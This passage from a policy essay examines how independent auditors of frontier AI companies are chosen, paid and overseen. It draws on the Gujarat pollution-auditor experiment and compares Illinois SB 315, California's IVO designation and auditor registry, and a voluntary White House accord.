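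Evidence of an incident is often scattered and easily lost or overwritten before the company learns of the problem, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Companies therefore need to keep records before an incident happens. An assessor who receives a serious disclosure should ask the company that same day to stop deleting logs.

Interviews can reveal incidents that are missing from the logs, and comparing the two sources gives a rough estimate of how many incidents are in neither. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. Suppose a search of the logs finds 20 incidents and separate interviews produce 15, of which 10 are also in the logs. The interviews revealed half of the logged incidents. If they also revealed half of all incidents, the total is about 30. The two sources produced 25 between them, so about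 five are in neither. The true total is probably higher, because dramatic incidents are more likely both to be logged and to be remembered.

Staff disclosures need checking too, since an employee may be mistaken or may resent a manager. The assessor should work out which records would exist if the claim were true and ask for a wider set that includes them. If someone reports that a launch on 3 May skipped its review, the assessor could request the forms and deployment logs for every release that spring. The company then can't easily tell which release prompted the request, or who reported it.

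## Who pays, licenses and checks the assessors

Whether an assessor learns of a skipped safety review from a log or a staff tip, reporting it is harder when the company chose the assessor, pays the bill and can hire somebody else next year. Most certifiers and financial auditors work on these terms.

Auditors have a reputation to protect. The Transparency Coalition, which advises US lawmakers on AI bills, gives the example of Arthur Andersen in its article *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The accounting firm collapsed after it signed off on the books of the energy company Enron, though fear for its reputation hadn't stopped it from signing.

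Credit ratings provide similar evidence. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business to lose.

### The auditor experiment in Gujarat

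Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, the Indian state where they also studied extra inspections. Since 1996 the state has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays an audit firm. The firm's staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollution and report to the plant and the regulator.

The system already had safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator certified audit teams and reviewed their certification every two years. Team members needed relevant degrees, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could also strike off auditors who filed false reports.

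These safeguards achieved little. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out. Auditors were apparently skipping some measurements and inventing the results.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly put 233 plants under a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

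- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

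Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. The auditors' figures tended to fall just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The table shows the share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| Plants | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
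| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the reformed plants, so better firms joining the scheme cannot fully explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine.

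The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the plants that cut their pollution were those furthest above it. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half. More honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where plants expected a severe penalty.

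Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They could not test the four parts separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but it began at the same time for every reformed plant. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people who repeated the readings might have started colluding with the auditors.

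### Which parts would work for AI

A government could easily copy the first part of the reform by choosing each frontier developer's assessor. When only a handful of groups can do the work, choosing at random matters less than preventing the company from picking a lenient assessor or dismissing a strict one. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an assessor of an AI company certainly does.

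Central payment is also practical. A fund could set fees by the size of the job and collect the money from developers, since a flat fee wouldn't suit companies of very different sizes. An audit at AAL-2, the second of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, would cost at least $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year.

Repeat checks work best on evidence that stays the same. A second team can repeat the comparison of sign-off forms with deployment logs, or rerun a safety test on a stored copy of the model. But it can't repeat an interview with a safety reviewer under the same conditions, because the reviewer has had time to think about the first interview and perhaps to hear what managers thought of it.

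AI assessors would also need more frequent checks than Gujarat's auditors. An audit team there could take on up to 15 plants a year. If each audit independently had a 20% chance of being rechecked, a team with 15 audits would have a 96% chance of at least one recheck, but an AI assessor with three clients would have only a 49% chance. Raising that to 96% would require about a 67% chance of a recheck for each audit.

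The accuracy bonus is the hardest part to copy. It could reward assessors for correctly counting unreviewed releases, but they might then focus on what a second team can count and overlook problems that are harder to count, such as pressure on the safety reviewer. Penalties also matter, because if nobody acts on a bad report, an AI company has as little reason to change as a Gujarat plant that was slightly over the pollution limit.

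### Public assessors, licensed assessors or free choice

There are three main ways to organise assessment. A public body can assess companies itself, private assessors can work under a public licence, or companies can hire whomever they like.

Stein and colleagues studied nine American auditing regimes and found that public bodies do more of the work under four conditions: the information is sensitive, checking a company's claims is expensive, the risks are uncertain, and failures could seriously harm outsiders. Public bodies also do more in industries with a few large companies. In aviation, they are heavily involved in developing audits and in collecting and judging evidence. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors. When the stakes are lower, efficiency matters more, and the work tends to go to whoever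 already has the staff and skills.

Stein and colleagues would leave governance audits to private firms under public oversight, but their criteria seem to favour a larger public role at frontier developers. Auditors there handle very sensitive information, must work hard to verify what the company says, and deal with a few companies whose failures could harm many people. Private audits also missed the problem at Facebook.

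Assessment by public bodies can also fail, as the FAA's oversight of Boeing showed, and a government may be lenient with a company whose products it buys.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Main weakness | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public body assesses | The government | Few skilled staff; political pressure | EU AI Office's tests of models; evaluators under the proposed SAFE AI Act |
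| Private assessors work under a public licence | Usually the company, from an approved list | The company can choose the most lenient name on the list | The EU's notified bodies; California's planned scheme |
| Companies hire whomever they like | The company | Nobody outside checks competence or independence | Illinois's yearly audits, with some limits on financial ties; the White House accord |

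Assessors can be both licensed and appointed by an outside body. Stein and colleagues suggest a pool of auditors, funded by a mix of public money and industry fees, from which firms would be appointed to each audit for their expertise. That would be close to the Gujarat reform.

### Illinois's yearly audits

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws.

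The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 1 January 2028, these companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply.

The framework must describe how the company reviews risk assessments when it decides to release a model or use it extensively in-house. A sign-off rule like the one in the release example would belong there. The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied" and explain any material deviations. In the report, the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough power.

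An auditor can't answer those questions well by reading policies. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from transparency to verification. But the Act gives auditors access only to "materials" they reasonably need, which should include deployment logs and minutes. It doesn't mention interviews or attending meetings, so a company could refuse both, and the auditor would have to argue that accepted auditing standards require them.

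A lenient auditor could therefore meet many of the Act's requirements by reviewing only documents. Readers of the audit report should be able to tell, because it has to describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information they reviewed. An employee who talks to the auditor takes a risk, since the Act's own whistleblower protections cover disclosures to officials and certain colleagues but not to auditors.

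The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The company can still replace the auditor the next year, which was a large part of the problem in Gujarat. The Act doesn't expressly bar an auditor who helped write the framework, although the report must disclose any conflicts of interest.

The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It makes the redactions itself and must describe and justify them. Even the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency are entitled only to a redacted version. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports could appear well after January 2028.

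A company that skips the audit, or breaks its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The Act has no penalty for an auditor who does poor work.

### California's registry and Virginia's study

California has passed two laws about auditors but doesn't require any company to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. It creates a state designation for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check AI developers. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, also has provisions on IVOs.

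*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, has skilled staff, and can reach conclusions free of the audited company's control. IVOs may charge that company market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO over problems such as conflicts of interest, poor records or cybersecurity lapses.

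The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to advise on the criteria. The engineers know how the systems work, but their employers would benefit from criteria that are easy to meet.

The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, called it a "landmark law" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. It will have little immediate effect on AI companies, since they can ignore it. Their main incentive to take part is that a court may consider an audit as evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system, though the audit doesn't settle the case.

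The other law, AB 1405, requires auditors to register. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls that AI companies need in order to comply with state law. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

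Registration is weaker than a licence. The digest describes a fee, a duty to supply information, and standards of independence and integrity, but no test of competence. Competence matters more for IVO designation, which is optional.

Neither Californian law gives auditors a right to see anything at an AI company. SB 813 lets applicants propose their own methods, so an IVO could work mainly from documents unless the agency's criteria rule that out. AB 1405 requires an auditor to give the company a signed statement that the audit followed the law, but the digest mentions no duty to publish the report.

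Virginia has so far only ordered a study. HB 797 directs a state commission on technology to recommend legislation for licensing IVOs, according to the Transparency Coalition, which expects lawmakers to consider a bill in early 2027. HB 797 itself doesn't require any company to have an audit.

Illinois's audit duty begins on the day California's criteria for IVOs are due, and a year before California's registry has to open. The first Illinois audits will probably have to use auditors that no state has approved.

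### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

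- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
- an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems

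The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

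The auditors therefore arrive a month before the standards they are supposed to audit against. That could be useful if they are free to criticise a draft, but an auditor who helps to write the standards will later judge their own advice. The auditors also don't have to finish by any set date, so a company can meet the December deadline just by signing a contract.

Desai criticises the accord for not specifying who is qualified to conduct the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells AI audits, but the criticism seems right, because a company could hire a friendly consultancy for a two-week review of its policies and say it had kept its promise under the accord.

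| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies have an audit? | Yes, every year | No | A voluntary promise |
| Who may audit? | Anyone with demonstrated competence and no financial interest in the company | Registered auditors from 2029; IVO status is optional | Not defined |
| What may the auditor see? | Materials they reasonably need | No right of access | A matter for the contract |
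| Who sees the result? | The public and officials, with redactions | The company | The company's board committee |
| When does it start? | 1 January 2028 | Criteria by 1 January 2028; registry by 1 January 2029 | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Could documents alone be enough? | Largely, with a lenient auditor | Yes, unless the agency's criteria say otherwise | Yes |

Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document that requires audits at least as strict as its own, so a company subject to both might need only one audit. The accord is unlikely to qualify because it doesn't require anything.

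### Few assessors and many ties

All these schemes need people who can do the work. When Illinois's legislature passed its bill, MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* noted that the AI safety community had about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

Governance audits need two kinds of expertise that rarely go together. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers might use them, while professional auditors know how to examine governance, controls and evidence. An evaluator might find a flaw in a safety test but not think to ask for a complete list of releases, and an auditor might match every release to a form without noticing that the test attached to each form was worthless. A mixed team is the obvious solution, but it is also the most expensive.

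The accord's deadline makes the shortage worse because all six companies need an auditor at once. Suppose each wanted a team like the one Apollo is sending to OpenAI, with six people for four months. They would need 36 people if they all started together, but only 12 if they went two at a time over a year. Companies with the same deadline have little reason to wait for each other, but a public body that assigned assessors could spread out the work.

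Strict independence rules can also worsen the shortage, since the people who understand frontier models best have often worked at the companies that build them, or hope to. California's lawmakers loosened the independence rules in AB 1405. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final version only bars them from seeking or accepting one while they take part in the audit. The draft also had a fixed 12-month ban on auditing a recent employer. The final version replaces this with a general ban on audits by anyone with a relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

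The looser rule keeps more people available, but an auditor who hopes to join the company soon after the audit has a reason to be lenient. A better compromise might be to keep the 12-month wait for whoever leads the audit and signs the report, and let junior staff move sooner.

Depending on a company for access can influence an assessor, as money can. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI but needs the company's permission to access the models it wants to study. A nonprofit that publishes a harsh report may lose such access, which can hurt a research group as much as losing a client hurts an accounting firm. A central fund wouldn't solve this. The assessor would need a legal right of access, or at least an agreement that the company can't end because of a bad report.

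### Who audits the auditors

Financial auditing has had an overseer of this kind in the United States since 2002. After Enron collapsed, Congress put the auditors of public companies under a private nonprofit corporation, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It decides who may audit these companies, investigates auditors and fines them.

Congress still lets companies choose and pay their auditors, however. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but that Congress did not adopt the idea.

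AI has no equivalent yet. Desai wants independent quality reviews of assessors' work but doesn't say who should carry them out. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an early version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to set standards for AI auditors and write procedures for suspending them. The final law gives a similar job to an existing agency. Accreditation bodies oversee certifiers of AI management systems, but not groups such as METR or Apollo.

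Stein and colleagues recommend that national AI safety bodies review audits by others. The Gujarat experiment supports repeating part of the audit work soon afterwards and without warning, because even a careful report may describe work that nobody did. In the release example, if the overseer counted fifteen releases and the auditor had reported twelve, the overseer would need to find out whether the company had hidden three or the auditor hadn't looked.

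The overseer also needs the auditor's records. In California, an IVO can lose its status for failing to keep adequate documentation, but in Illinois, a company can restrict an auditor from taking notes or from copying and keeping materials, to protect its secrets. An auditor who obeyed such restrictions might be unable to show an overseer what they had checked. One solution is to lock the auditor's working papers in a room at the company that only the auditor and the overseer can open. Illinois would have to change its law to allow this, because its officials currently have no right to inspect the audit evidence at the company or to see the full report.
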